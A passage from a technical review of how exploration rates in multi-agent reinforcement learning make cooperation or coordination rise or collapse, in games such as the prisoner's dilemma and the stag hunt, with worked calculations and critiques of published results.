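Exploration can also help a pair to begin cooperating. In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) simulated two learners without memory that started with a slight preference for defection. Each received 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 2.5 and its partner −0.5. D_g is therefore 0.5 and D_r is 1.5, so a lone cooperator loses far more than in the investment game. The table gives the results of 90 runs of 10,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.5.

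| ε | Runs in which the pair left mutual defection | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 27% | 11% |
| 0.075 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 7% |

The last column follows from the average payoffs Compte reports. When only one agent defects, the two agents' payoffs average 1, the same as when both defect, so any average above 1 must come from mutual cooperation.

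With very little exploration, pairs rarely escaped defection. With more, nearly all escaped, but they cooperated in fewer rounds overall because the cooperative phases were shorter. Cooperation was most frequent at an intermediate exploration rate of about 0.075.

Mutual defection is hard to escape because one agent trying cooperation alone reinforces defection. That agent receives −0.5, which lowers its estimated value of cooperation, while its partner receives 2.5, which raises the partner's estimated value of defection. They receive 2 each only if both try cooperation in the same round. This happens about six times in 10,000 rounds at ε = 0.05 and about 100 times at ε = 0.2.

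A few such coincidences help only if the agents learn fast. When lone experiments have pushed the value of cooperation as low as they can, the update rule implies that two joint experiments in a row will raise it above the value of defection at a learning rate of 0.5. It takes three at a rate of 0.3 and nine at 0.1. This fits Compte's results, in which no pair with a learning rate of 0.1 escaped at any exploration rate up to 0.2. At ε = 0.2, those pairs still cooperated jointly in about 1% of rounds, which is what random choices alone would produce.

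Compte also explains why pairs that have escaped mutual defection sometimes fall back into it. The two agents rarely lose their preference for cooperation in the same round. One defects first, and a phase follows in which both switch frequently between actions. Defection looks better to both agents after a round in which only one defects, and worse after a round in which both do. Mutual defection can therefore bring them back to cooperation together, but it also lowers their values. If the phase lasts too long, the value of defection falls to 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Further mutual defection then no longer lowers that value, and the agents are trapped.

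Banchio and Mantegazza's formula leaves out this danger because it assumes that agents have identical values, so they always switch together. It also assumes tiny learning steps, which rules out escape from defection because a few lucky joint experiments can never add up to a large change. Compte's results are therefore a better guide for agents that learn quickly or start from unfavourable values.

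### How long the mistake can last

Without exploration, a mistaken preference for cooperation can last forever. Xu and Zhao (2024) show this in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. If two agents cooperate and neither ever tries defection, each agent's estimate of the value of cooperation settles at its long-run level, while its estimate of the value of defection never changes. Both agents keep cooperating as long as their estimates for defection are lower, however wrong those estimates are.

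Xu and Zhao then add epsilon-greedy exploration and prove that cooperation disappears in the long run when exploration is very rare but never stops. This happens because a series of isolated experiments can lead a pair from cooperation to defection, but leaving stable defection takes at least two experiments close together. Halving ε makes phases of cooperation last about twice as long and phases of defection at least four times as long, so a pair spends a smaller share of its time cooperating.

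This helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. In a short experiment whose agents start out cooperating, less exploration means more cooperation, because few pairs have had time to correct their values. In a long experiment, or one whose agents start out defecting, too little exploration can mean less cooperation, as it did in Compte's simulations. The theorem covers only the limit in which exploration becomes extremely rare, so it does not rule out frequent cooperation at ε = 0.1, where cycles can keep restarting it.

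Cooperation can take far longer to collapse than any practical experiment lasts. In simulated price competition with 100 prices, Xu and Zhao found that the time until both agents charged the competitive price was inversely proportional to ε and grew very rapidly with the discount factor. They trace the delay to a second effect of exploration. When an agent tries a price that earns little, the update to that price's value still includes the discounted value of the agent's best action. If that value is high, the poor price gains value too, and the agent may later return to it and have to relearn that it earns little. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one agent from exploring unprofitable prices, the agents reached the competitive price in a reasonable time.

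For this reason, Xu and Zhao disagree with Banchio and Mantegazza about what sustains cooperation. They regard the coupled cycles as a symptom. In their account, values for low prices become too high, cycles gradually reduce them, and random exploration raises them again. The two theories also use different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning steps shrink while exploration stays constant, so rare coincidences have no effect. Those coincidences decide the outcome in Xu and Zhao's limit, where exploration shrinks and the step size stays constant.

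Whether cooperation lasts also depends on the exploration rule. According to Xu and Zhao, Dolgopolov showed in 2024 that mutual cooperation can survive in the long run under Boltzmann exploration, if certain conditions hold. Under that rule, the worse defection currently looks to an agent, the less often the agent tests it. An agent that greatly underestimates defection therefore rarely tries it and rarely corrects the mistake, as happened during the two million steps in Goll and colleagues' simulation.

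### Correcting an error or corrupting an estimate

For agents without memory, defection is the better action from the start, and more exploration can end cooperation by making their value estimates more accurate. In Weng and Lee's explanation, by contrast, exploration prevents a shared network from learning accurate values. The loss of reciprocity between agents with memory is also different, because there exploration changes which action is better.

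Economists have made a similar argument about pricing algorithms. Abada and Lambin, cited by Meylahn and Schäfer, attribute much apparent collusion to exploration that fades before the algorithms have learned enough. Cooperation that depends on poor learning should disappear as algorithms improve. This may not apply to agents that remember the last round, because their cooperation can survive constant exploration.

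Researchers could use the value estimates to tell whether exploration is correcting an error or corrupting learning in a given experiment. The estimated gap in favour of defection should approach its true size if exploration is correcting an error, and shrink towards zero or vary unpredictably if it is corrupting learning. In Weng and Lee's main checks, the true gap would have been 0.25 if neighbours had not responded to past actions at all. Agents with that gap would have cooperated about 8% of the time at the evaluation temperature of 0.10.

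Weng and Lee instead measured a gap that shrank towards zero as exploration rose. Correction alone therefore does not explain their result, unless the neighbours still responded just enough to make the two actions almost equally good. An experimenter could distinguish the explanations by freezing the trained network, letting one agent cooperate or defect many times in each state, and comparing the rewards that follow with the network's estimates.

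## Why does exploration favour the safer outcome in coordination games?

In a coordination game such as the stag hunt, cooperating earns a higher reward if the partner is likely enough to cooperate too. Two agents without memory can therefore cooperate even when their value estimates are accurate, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Exploration can still end their cooperation, because an agent that hunts the stag loses heavily whenever its partner randomly chooses the hare, while an agent that hunts the hare is safe.

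### How reliable a partner has to be

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, analyse a stag hunt in which the hare is worth the same whatever the partner does. An agent receives r_c if both hunt the stag, r_s if it hunts the stag alone, and r_h if it hunts the hare. When the partner hunts the stag with probability q, the stag is worth q × r_c + (1 − q) × r_s on average. This equals r_h when q is

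p* = (r_h − r_s) / (r_c − r_s).

The stag is the better choice above p*, and the hare is better below it. The threshold p* is D_r / (D_r − D_g) written in terms of the payoffs. With r_c = 5, r_h = 2 and r_s = −5, it equals 0.7.

If the partner prefers the stag but picks a random action with probability ε, it hunts the stag with probability 1 − ε/2. The hare becomes the better choice once ε exceeds 2 × (1 − p*). In the table, r_c stays at 5 and r_h at 2.

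| Payoff for hunting the stag alone | p* | Exploration by the partner that makes the hare better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | None |
| −1 | 0.50 | None |
| −5 | 0.70 | Above 60% |
| −20 | 0.88 | Above 24% |

These limits apply to an agent that knows the averages. A learner can switch much earlier because it reacts to individual rounds. For example, an agent might have a learning rate of 0.1, give no weight to the future, and value the stag at 5 and the hare at 2. If hunting the stag alone yields −5, four failed hunts in a row push the stag's value below 2 (5, 4, 3.1, 2.29, 1.56). If it yields −20, two failures are enough (5, 2.5, 0.25). With a partner that explores at ε = 0.1, four failures in a row happen about once in 170,000 rounds, but two in a row happen about once in 420. Once the stag's value falls below the hare's, the agent switches to the hare, and its partner, now hunting the stag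 alone, soon does the same.

In a stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one where both players hunt stag, because it gives both of them more. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against a partner who chooses at random with equal odds, so hare is risk-dominant whenever p* is above one half. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give a condition that also covers players with different payoffs. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. With payoffs 5, 2 and −5, a player loses 7 by leaving the hare equilibrium alone and 3 by leaving the stag equilibrium alone. The products are 49 for hare and 9 for stag, so hare is risk-dominant.

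Heavy exploration makes any partner choose each action about half the time, and the best response to such a partner is the risk-dominant action. Exploration therefore favours the hare only if p* is above one half. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) describes earlier results in which learning automata, which are simpler than Q-learners, can also end up at the risk-dominant outcome if they keep making random choices. It gives the same reason, which is that an agent loses payoff when its partner deviates.

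### Early evidence from games with a common reward

Researchers first studied this problem in games where both agents always receive the same reward. Neither agent can gain at the other's expense, so the temptation to do so cannot explain a failure to coordinate. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced two such games, the climbing game and the penalty game. The climbing game has the following payoffs.

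| Climbing game | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to play a. At the start of learning, however, each agent faces a partner that chooses almost at random. For agent 1, action a is then worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 on average, b is worth −5.67 and c is worth 1.67. Action c is also best for agent 2, at 3.67. Both agents therefore begin by playing c, although (c, c) is not an equilibrium.

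From there the agents can improve one step at a time. Agent 1 discovers that playing b against c yields 6 instead of 5. Agent 2 then discovers that playing b against b yields 7 instead of 6. The improvement stops at (b, b), because an agent that tries a alone now gets −30. Claus and Boutilier observed this sequence in their simulations. They also argued that learners whose exploration gradually declines will almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

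In the penalty game, the best outcomes are both agents playing a and both playing c, each worth 10. If one plays a and the other c, both receive a penalty k. Both playing b is worth 2, and every other combination is worth 0. Against a partner who chooses at random, a and c are each worth (10 + k)/3 on average and b is worth 2/3, so b looks best whenever k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that agents reached one of the best outcomes less often as the penalty grew. Some still did, because a few early rounds happened to make a or c look good.

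Matignon and colleagues later formally defined the trap in these games. An equilibrium is "shadowed" by another joint action if one agent's deviation from the equilibrium can bring a lower payoff than any single agent's deviation from the other joint action. In the climbing game, the payoff can fall to −30 when one agent deviates from (a, a), while no single deviation from (c, c) gives less than 0. In a stag hunt, the loss falls on the agent that keeps hunting stag, not on the one that deviates, but it has the same effect on what the hunter learns.

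Shadowed equilibria aggravate the alter-exploration problem, in which agents mistake a partner's random actions for a change of policy. Matignon and colleagues tested this with two plain Q-learners that each explored at a constant rate of 5%. In one state, an agent could choose a safe path worth 7 or a path on which both agents then had to pick the same action. When there was no penalty for a mismatch, the agents learned the cooperative path in every trial. When the penalty was 100, they learned it in only 6% of trials and took the safe path in the rest. If each agent has two actions at that point, exploration alone causes a mismatch in about 5% of attempts, which makes the average penalty about 5 per attempt. Taking the safe path may therefore have been a reasonable response to the exploration, not only a learning error.

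The cooling schedule also matters. In the penalty game with k = −100, Matignon and colleagues started the temperature at 5,000, multiplied it by a fixed factor after every round and stopped after 3,000 rounds.

| Factor per round | Rounds until the temperature falls below 1 | Trials that reached a best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 848 | 62% |
| 0.995 | 1,700 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 2,835 | 97% |
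| 0.998 | Not within the run | 73% |

Fast cooling fixed the agents' choices before they had learned much, and with the slowest cooling the temperature was still about 12 at the end. Early random play also does not make failure certain, given the 97% success rate. But even with careful tuning, plain Q-learners found the best outcome in the climbing game in only 16% of trials.

Adding agents made the task harder when the rewards were random. In a larger version of the penalty game with random rewards, plain Q-learners succeeded in 100% of trials with two agents and 98% with three, but in only 6% with four and 10% with five. With fixed rewards, they succeeded in every trial with up to five agents, so adding explorers was not enough to cause failure.

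### How a small rise in exploration can remove cooperation

Leonardos and Piliouras studied what happens when agents already cooperate and then explore more. Their agents learn separately, use Boltzmann exploration and have no memory of past rounds. In the stag hunt with payoffs 5, 2 and −5, if both agents hunt the stag with probability x, the stag is worth 5x − 5(1 − x) − 2 = 10x − 7 more than the hare. At temperature T, behaviour is steady only if

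x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(10x − 7)/T)).

At low temperatures, this equation has a cooperative solution near x = 1 and a safe solution near x = 0. A third solution between them is unstable, so agents move away from it. The table gives the two stable solutions.

| Temperature | Cooperative solution | Safe solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 98% | Below 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 92% | Below 0.1% |
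| 1 | None | 0.1% |
| 2 | None | 3.5% |
| 5 | None | 32% |

At a temperature of about 0.91, the cooperative solution meets the unstable solution and both disappear, which is called a saddle-node bifurcation. Agents still hunt the stag about 90% of the time just below this temperature, but just above it, the only steady behaviour left is to hunt the stag less than 0.1% of the time.

Hunting the stag is still the better choice when cooperation begins to unravel, because a partner who cooperates 90% of the time is well above the threshold of 70%. Cooperation unravels through a feedback loop. A less reliable partner reduces the advantage of the stag, and under the Boltzmann rule a smaller advantage makes the agent choose more randomly, so it becomes less reliable too. If both agents start at 95% with a temperature of 1 and repeatedly adjust to each other's latest behaviour, their cooperation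 rates fall to 92%, 90%, 88%, 86%, 84%, 80%, 73%, 57%, 21% and 0.7%. The decline is slow at first and accelerates once the rate nears the threshold.

Epsilon-greedy agents do not have this feedback, because they deviate equally often whether the advantage is large or small. So they can keep cooperating with up to 60% exploration in this game if they know the averages, while Boltzmann agents stop cooperating at a temperature where they deviate only 10% of the time.

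With a harsher penalty, the bifurcation happens at a lower temperature. If a lone hunter gets −20, the advantage of the stag is 25x − 22, and the cooperative solution disappears at a temperature of about 0.65, where agents still cooperate about 97% of the time. More exploration and a heavier loss for exploited cooperators therefore combine to undermine cooperation here too, although mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

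Exploration by one agent can be enough to produce the safer outcome. If the other agent always picks the better action, it keeps hunting the stag until the explorer does so at a rate below 0.70. This happens at a temperature of about 3.5 with a penalty of −5, and about 1.5 with a penalty of −20. A lone explorer has to explore more than two agents that explore together, because its partner adds no randomness.

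### Why less exploration does not bring cooperation back

Once cooperation has collapsed, lowering the temperature leaves the agents at the safe solution, which exists at every temperature. Raising it further does not help either, because more random choice moves each agent's probability of choosing stag closer to 50% but never above it, and both agents would have to exceed 70% to return to the stag. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that a symmetric game of this kind has no symmetric steady state between 50% and the threshold, so the agents cannot move gradually from one solution to the other.

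Runs of a stag hunt with a threshold of 0.60 confirmed this. Exploration either started high and fell to zero, or started low, rose, and then fell again. In every run, both agents ended up hunting the hare, even when they had started close to both hunting the stag.

The lost reward can be arbitrarily large, because a high payoff does not protect mutual cooperation if defecting against a cooperator yields nearly as much. Leonardos and Piliouras construct a game in which each player gets 2M if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 2M − 1. A player who deviates alone loses 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from mutual defection, so cooperating is better only when the other player cooperates with probability above 2/3, whatever the value of M. With M = 50, a temporary burst of exploration can permanently reduce each agent's payoff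 from 100 to 2.

The result depends on how well the agents' interests align. In the battle of the sexes, both agents want to coordinate, but each prefers a different outcome. The steady states in this game form a connected surface, and agents may return to their original equilibrium after exploring. The outcome they reach depends on how strongly each agent explores and when.

The equations also describe average behaviour. They assume that agents play many rounds between policy changes, and Goll and colleagues accept this type of model in that case. Agents that play fewer rounds between changes can leave either equilibrium by chance. Geng and colleagues simulated a stag hunt between two players that shared one set of values and started from defection. The players switched to cooperation sooner when each update used a smaller batch of rounds. Geng and colleagues also calculated that, when exploration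 is rare, the players spend more time cooperating than defecting if cooperation is risk-dominant (R + S > T + P). So a collapse need not be permanent when learning is noisy, but risk dominance still determines which outcome the players spend most of their time in.

### What aversion to risk does to the threshold

In a stag hunt, being more cautious about an unreliable partner makes cooperation harder, because hunting the stag is the risky action. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, derive the effect exactly for populations whose members are matched at random. Their agents value an uncertain payoff X at (1/β) × log E[exp(βX)], where E is the average. A negative β gives more weight to bad results, and a positive β to good ones. With payoffs 5, 2 and −5, their formula gives these thresholds.

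| β | Attitude | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Risk-averse | 0.87 |
| −0.1 | Risk-averse | 0.80 |
| 0 | Neutral | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | Risk-seeking | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Risk-seeking | 0.48 |

As agents become more risk-averse, the threshold approaches 1, so hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the partner is almost certain to hunt it too. If agents are risk-seeking enough, the threshold falls below one half, and random mistakes favour cooperation instead.

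Once agents have settled on an action, caution protects them from a partner's noisy behaviour. In the experiments of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), strongly risk-averse agents settled on the hare and earned a team return of about 20, while less risk-averse ones settled on the stag and earned about 60. When a partner's behaviour became noisy, the hare hunters kept most of their return and the stag hunters' return dropped sharply. The payoffs were 4, 2 and 0, which put the one-round threshold at exactly one half. Neither outcome is therefore risk-dominant, although the paper calls the hare risk-dominant. The agents' attitude to risk probably decided which outcome they reached.

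Ganguly and colleagues call the same effect the EVaR paradox, after entropic value-at-risk, a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. They approximate a risk-averse agent's value for an action as its average reward minus β times the standard deviation. The hare's reward never varies, so the penalty lowers only the stag's value. They give the new threshold as p* + β × √(p*(1 − p*)) / (r_c − r_s). Dividing by r_c − r_s is a mistake, because that difference is a factor on both sides of the underlying equation and cancels. With β = 0.1 and payoffs 5, 2 and −5, the printed formula raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.705, while the corrected one raises it to about 0.75. Their conclusion still holds, but with these payoffs the effect is about ten times as large as they state.

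### Whether partner noise causes an exponential collapse

Ganguly and colleagues also offer a theory of how cooperation collapses during learning. Their agents use policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. After each action, the agent compares the reward with a baseline, such as its recent average, and makes the action more likely if the reward was higher. For an agent that starts slightly above the threshold, by a distance d, they give its probability of cooperating after t steps as

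p(t) ≈ p* + d × exp(−λδt).

Here δ is the partner's exploration rate, and λ is the learning rate times p*. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the agent falls below p* and then settles irreversibly on the hare.

The formula does not support this conclusion. The exponential term shrinks towards zero but stays positive, so an agent that starts at 0.75 approaches 0.70 and never crosses it. The formula also predicts a decline for any amount of exploration. But as long as the partner hunts the stag more than 70% of the time, hunting it earns more on average, so the average update should make cooperation more likely.

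Exploration can still cause a collapse near the threshold. If a partner picks randomly in 20% of rounds and hunts the stag in 75% of the rest, it hunts the stag 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. That is the threshold, so any further exploration makes the hare the better choice. A partner that always prefers the stag would have to pick randomly in 60% of rounds to fall that low.

Ganguly and colleagues argue more convincingly that learning is least reliable near the threshold. If the partner cooperates 75% of the time, the stag earns only 0.5 more than the hare on average, but its reward has a standard deviation of 4.3. An agent would need about 75 stag hunts before the typical error in its average reward fell to 0.5. Until then, chance can easily push its behaviour in the wrong direction.

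### An algorithm that discounts unpredictable partners

To keep agents cooperating, Ganguly and colleagues propose Robust Adaptive Trust-Region Learning, or RATTL. It leaves rewards unchanged and instead reduces how much the agent learns from hunting the stag with an unpredictable partner:

1. The agent keeps a running estimate, p̂, of how often its partner cooperates.
2. It calculates a trust factor, 1 / (1 + β × p̂ × (1 − p̂)).
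3. After hunting the stag, it multiplies its update by this factor. After hunting the hare, it makes the full update.
4. It raises β when its reward falls and lowers β towards a target when the reward recovers.

With β = 1, the factor is 0.8 for a partner that cooperates half the time, 0.92 for one that cooperates 90% of the time, and 1 for a fully predictable partner. The factor therefore reduces an update by at most a fifth.

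Ganguly and colleagues claim that this lowers the threshold for cooperation to p* − β × p*(1 − p*) / (r_c − r_s). With payoffs of 5, 2 and −5 and β = 1, the formula gives 0.679, but their table of predictions lists 0.58.

The baseline determines whether the threshold moves. If the baseline equals the agent's current average reward, the stag's reward is above it exactly when the hare's is below it. Shrinking one of the two updates then changes the speed of learning but not its direction, so the threshold stays at 0.70. If the baseline is still at 4 because the agents cooperated until recently, the threshold falls to about 0.65. A baseline below the value of the hare would raise the threshold. RATTL can therefore help an agent keep cooperating through a short disturbance, but it does not make cooperation worthwhile with a partner that remains unreliable.

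In the main experiment, Ganguly and colleagues compared RATTL with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, over 3,000 episodes. PPO settled on hunting the stag about 63% of the time, while RATTL with β = 1 reached stable cooperation. In another test, which added noise to the partner's strategy, PPO hunted the stag about 75% of the time and RATTL more than 92%. With β = −1, which enlarges the updates after a stag hunt, RATTL hunted the stag only about 10% of the time.

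These results do not test the problem that motivates the algorithm, because the partner was not a learner. Its strategy was drawn at random at every step, so it could not react to the agent and set off the vicious circle of mutual adjustment. If the draw treated both actions alike, the partner cooperated half the time on average. With a threshold above one half, the hare was therefore the better choice, and RATTL learned the wrong action more thoroughly than PPO did. With a threshold below one half, cooperation was risk-dominant, and exploration would have favoured it anyway.

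Ganguly and colleagues do not state the payoffs for this experiment, but they can be partly inferred from the reported welfare. RATTL achieved 2.88 times the welfare of safe play and PPO 2.51 times, while the best possible welfare was 1.85 times what RATTL achieved and 2.13 times what PPO achieved. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 5.3 for each algorithm. If both ratios come from the same runs, the best outcome was worth about 5.3 times the safe one, compared with 2.5 times in the game with payoffs 5, 2 and −5. The predictions for that game therefore probably do not apply to this experiment.

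The meaning of β also changes within the paper. The main results describe β = 1 as risk-seeking and β = −1 as risk-averse, but a figure in the appendix reverses the labels. In that figure, agents with β = 1 or 2 drop to about 50% cooperation when partner noise reaches 40%, while risk-neutral agents and those with β = −1 stay above 90%. The setting that did best in the main experiment is among the worst in this one. The two results could be compatible if β acted on rewards in one experiment and on updates in the other, but the paper does not say so.

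The same figure contradicts the claim that ordinary learners stop cooperating when their partner is noisy. The threshold explains this result without a special mechanism. If 40% noise means that the partner chooses at random in 40% of rounds, the partner still hunts the stag 80% of the time. This is above the threshold of 0.70 for payoffs 5, 2 and −5, so a risk-neutral agent should keep cooperating, but a sufficiently risk-averse one should not.

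### Coordination between strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

The threshold does not apply directly to single rounds of the games that Weng and Lee used, because defecting is always better in a single round. But memory can turn a repeated prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game between whole strategies. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose two players choose between always defecting and win-stay, lose-shift, and judge each strategy by its average payoff over many rounds. D_g and D_r both equal D, and each player picks a random action with probability ε.

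Without exploration, two players who use win-stay, lose-shift earn 1 per round, and two who always defect earn 0. If they choose differently, the player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every other round and averages −D/2, while the defector averages (1 + D)/2. For D below 1 these payoffs form a stag hunt, and its threshold is exactly D. With exploration, the threshold becomes

p* = D / (1 − ε)².

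Here p* is how likely the partner must be to use win-stay, lose-shift for that strategy to pay.

| D | p* if ε = 0 | p* if ε = 0.1 | p* if ε = 0.3 | Exploration that makes defecting risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | Above 55% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.51 | Above 29% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.82 | Above 11% |

Harsher payoffs and more exploration both raise the threshold, and each strengthens the other's effect. At D = 0.25, always defecting becomes risk-dominant at an exploration rate close to 0.3. Barfuss and Meylahn's separate learners showed little cooperation at 0.3, although win-stay, lose-shift was still an equilibrium. The calculation covers only pairs of agents and two strategies. The threshold should be higher on Weng and Lee's grid, where each neighbour responds to four agents instead of one.

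## When does exploration help cooperation instead?

In a coordination game, heavy exploration favours the action that does best against an unpredictable partner, which can be cooperation. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which defection damages the environment. When the agents cared enough about the future, moderate exploration led them to cooperate from any starting point, but stronger exploration undermined cooperation.

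### A game in which defection does lasting damage

Two agents play in an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, an agent that cooperates loses c = 1 and its partner gains b = 5.

| Prosperous state | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| Defect | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Dividing by R − P gives D_g = D_r = 0.25, the harshness at which Weng and Lee ran most of their checks. But here, if either agent defects, the environment degrades and both receive nothing, whatever they do, until it recovers. It recovers with a probability of 0.05 per step, so the damage lasts 20 steps on average.

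With a discount factor of 0.9, the prosperous state is worth 40 to a pair that always cooperates there, and the degraded state is worth about 12. A lone defector gains 1 immediately but loses about 25 in discounted future rewards. This punishment comes automatically from the environment, so the agents do not have to learn to retaliate.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent whose partner defects cannot prevent the damage and only lowers its own payoff by cooperating. If both agents cooperate equally often, the equations imply that cooperating is the better action once they do so more than 48% of the time.

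### How exploration makes preferences fade

The agents use actor-critic learning. Each agent has its own critic, which estimates values, and actor, which stores the probability of each action. The agents play many rounds between updates, and the critics learn much faster than the actors. The analysis can therefore treat the values as correct for the agents' current behaviour.

Geng, Barfuss and colleagues describe each agent's preference by z, the logarithm of its probability of cooperating divided by its probability of defecting. A z of 0 means that both actions are equally likely, 2.2 means 90% cooperation, and −2.2 means 10%. Measured in suitable units of time, the preference changes as follows:

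dz/dt = D(z) − ηz

D(z) is the current action-value gap, the value of cooperating minus that of defecting. It strengthens the preference for whichever action is worth more. The term −ηz pulls the preference back towards zero, and pulls harder when the preference is stronger. The parameter η sets the amount of exploration.

Without exploration, every past advantage stays in z. If an agent has long found defection better, cooperation must build up an equally large advantage to cancel the resulting preference. With exploration, past advantages fade over a time of about 1/η, so a habit weakens once its action is no longer more valuable. For example, if the two actions became equally valuable, an agent that had cooperated 99% of the time would cooperate only 84% of the time after 1/η.

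This exploration is unusual because the agents already know the values of both actions, so they learn nothing from it. The fading comes from entropy regularisation, a common addition to learning algorithms that rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) likewise argues that entropy regularisation stabilises multi-agent training for a reason unrelated to exploration.

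### How much exploration leads to cooperation

Geng, Barfuss and colleagues found that with a discount factor of 0.9, about half of all starting policies led to cooperation at η = 0.5, and the rest led to defection. At η = 1.5, every starting policy led to cooperation. At η = 3 and 5.5, exploration also weakened the preference for cooperating enough to undermine cooperation.

The agents' behaviour stops changing when z = D(z)/η, which is the Boltzmann rule with η as the temperature. Solving this equation gives the stable rates of cooperation in the prosperous state. If there are two such rates, the agents' starting policies determine which one they reach.

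| η | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or over 99% | 13% or over 99% |
| 1.5 | Over 99% | 39% |
| 3 | 52% or over 99% | 45% |
| 5.5 | 51% | 48% |

At η = 1.5, agents escape defection through a feedback loop. If its partner never cooperates, an agent loses 1 by cooperating, but exploration keeps it cooperating 34% of the time. When both agents do this, the environment sometimes stays prosperous, and the loss from cooperating shrinks to 0.56. The cooperation rate then rises to 41%, which shrinks the loss further, and the rate climbs to 44%, 47% and 49%. After that, the loss becomes a gain, and the rate keeps rising until the agents cooperate almost all the time. At η = 0.5, the same process stalls at a cooperation rate of 13%.

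The defecting equilibrium disappears at an η of about 0.89. Between there and about 1.96, almost full cooperation is the only steady outcome. Above 1.96, a new equilibrium appears in which the agents choose almost at random. At η = 3, two agents that start with the same cooperation rate keep cooperating only if that rate is above about 82%. The cooperative equilibrium remains until η reaches about 4.7, where the agents still cooperate 98% of the time, and then disappears abruptly.

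### Why a shorter horizon reverses the effect

At a discount factor of 0.5, a lone defection after mutual cooperation reduces future rewards by only 3.8. That is still more than the immediate gain of 1, so cooperation can be stable without exploration. But the rate above which cooperating is better than defecting rises from 48% to 64%.

Exploration pushes both agents towards cooperating 50% of the time. At a discount factor of 0.9, 50% is just above the threshold, so exploration removes the defecting equilibrium. At a discount factor of 0.5, 50% is below the threshold, so exploration removes the cooperative equilibrium, as in the stag hunt. That equilibrium disappears at an η of about 0.74, where cooperation drops from about 92% to 23%.

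Exploration therefore helps cooperation only in a narrow range of conditions. With these payoffs and this recovery rate, it can remove the defecting equilibrium only if the discount factor is above 0.83. At a discount factor of 0.9, the probability of recovery must stay below about 0.14 per step. If the environment recovers faster, the damage is too brief to make cooperation the better action against a partner who chooses at random.

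### Q-learners in a changing environment

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* studies epsilon-greedy Q-learners in a related game with two states, productive and degraded. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 5 in the productive state or 2 in the degraded state. Mutual cooperation keeps the game in the productive state or returns it there immediately, while any defection leads to the degraded state. As in the paper's test of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents started from defection and ε fell from 1 to 0.01. They consistently learned to cooperate in both states.

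Exploration cannot remove the defecting equilibrium in this game, because with these payoffs mutual defection meets the paper's stability condition at every ε. Exploration makes the equilibrium easier to leave, because the value gap in favour of defection is about 1 when exploration is rare but only 0.25 when both agents choose at random. The paper attributes the escape to sampling noise, which reverses a small gap more easily. It does not compare exploration schedules, so the contribution of the early random play is unknown.

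Too much exploration would also prevent cooperation here. Cooperating in both states is stable only up to an ε of about 0.84.

A small amount of exploration also helps by eliminating a fragile form of cooperation, in which two agents cooperate in the productive state and defect in the degraded one. Without exploration they would never leave the productive state, but an accidental defection moves them to the degraded state, where they stay until both happen to cooperate at once.

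That trap gives each agent a reason to change its strategy. Trying to cooperate in the degraded state lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and succeeds only if the partner happens to cooperate while exploring, which has probability ε/2. Success starts a productive period of about 1/ε rounds, each worth 4, so the expected gain is about 2 however small ε is, provided the agent's horizon covers the productive period. At a discount factor of 0.999, an ε of 0.001 is enough to make the fragile strategy unstable. Grim trigger becomes unstable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma for the same reason, which leaves win-stay, lose-shift as the cooperative equilibrium.

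Exploration doesn't help in these ways if cooperation has no later benefit. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds no true cooperative equilibrium at any ε in a single-round game with the same kind of payoffs. It finds only the mistaken cooperation that Banchio and Mantegazza described, with the same exploration threshold.

*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) reports a similar limit for agents that can signal each other before they play. Exploration generally increased cooperation, but not when responding to signals reduced payoffs too much or the dilemma was too strong. When the reduction was too large, only agents that always cooperated or always defected remained, and exploration could not restore cooperation among them.

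### Why the lattice experiment gave the opposite result

Several features differ between this model and the lattice experiment, in which more exploration always meant less cooperation.

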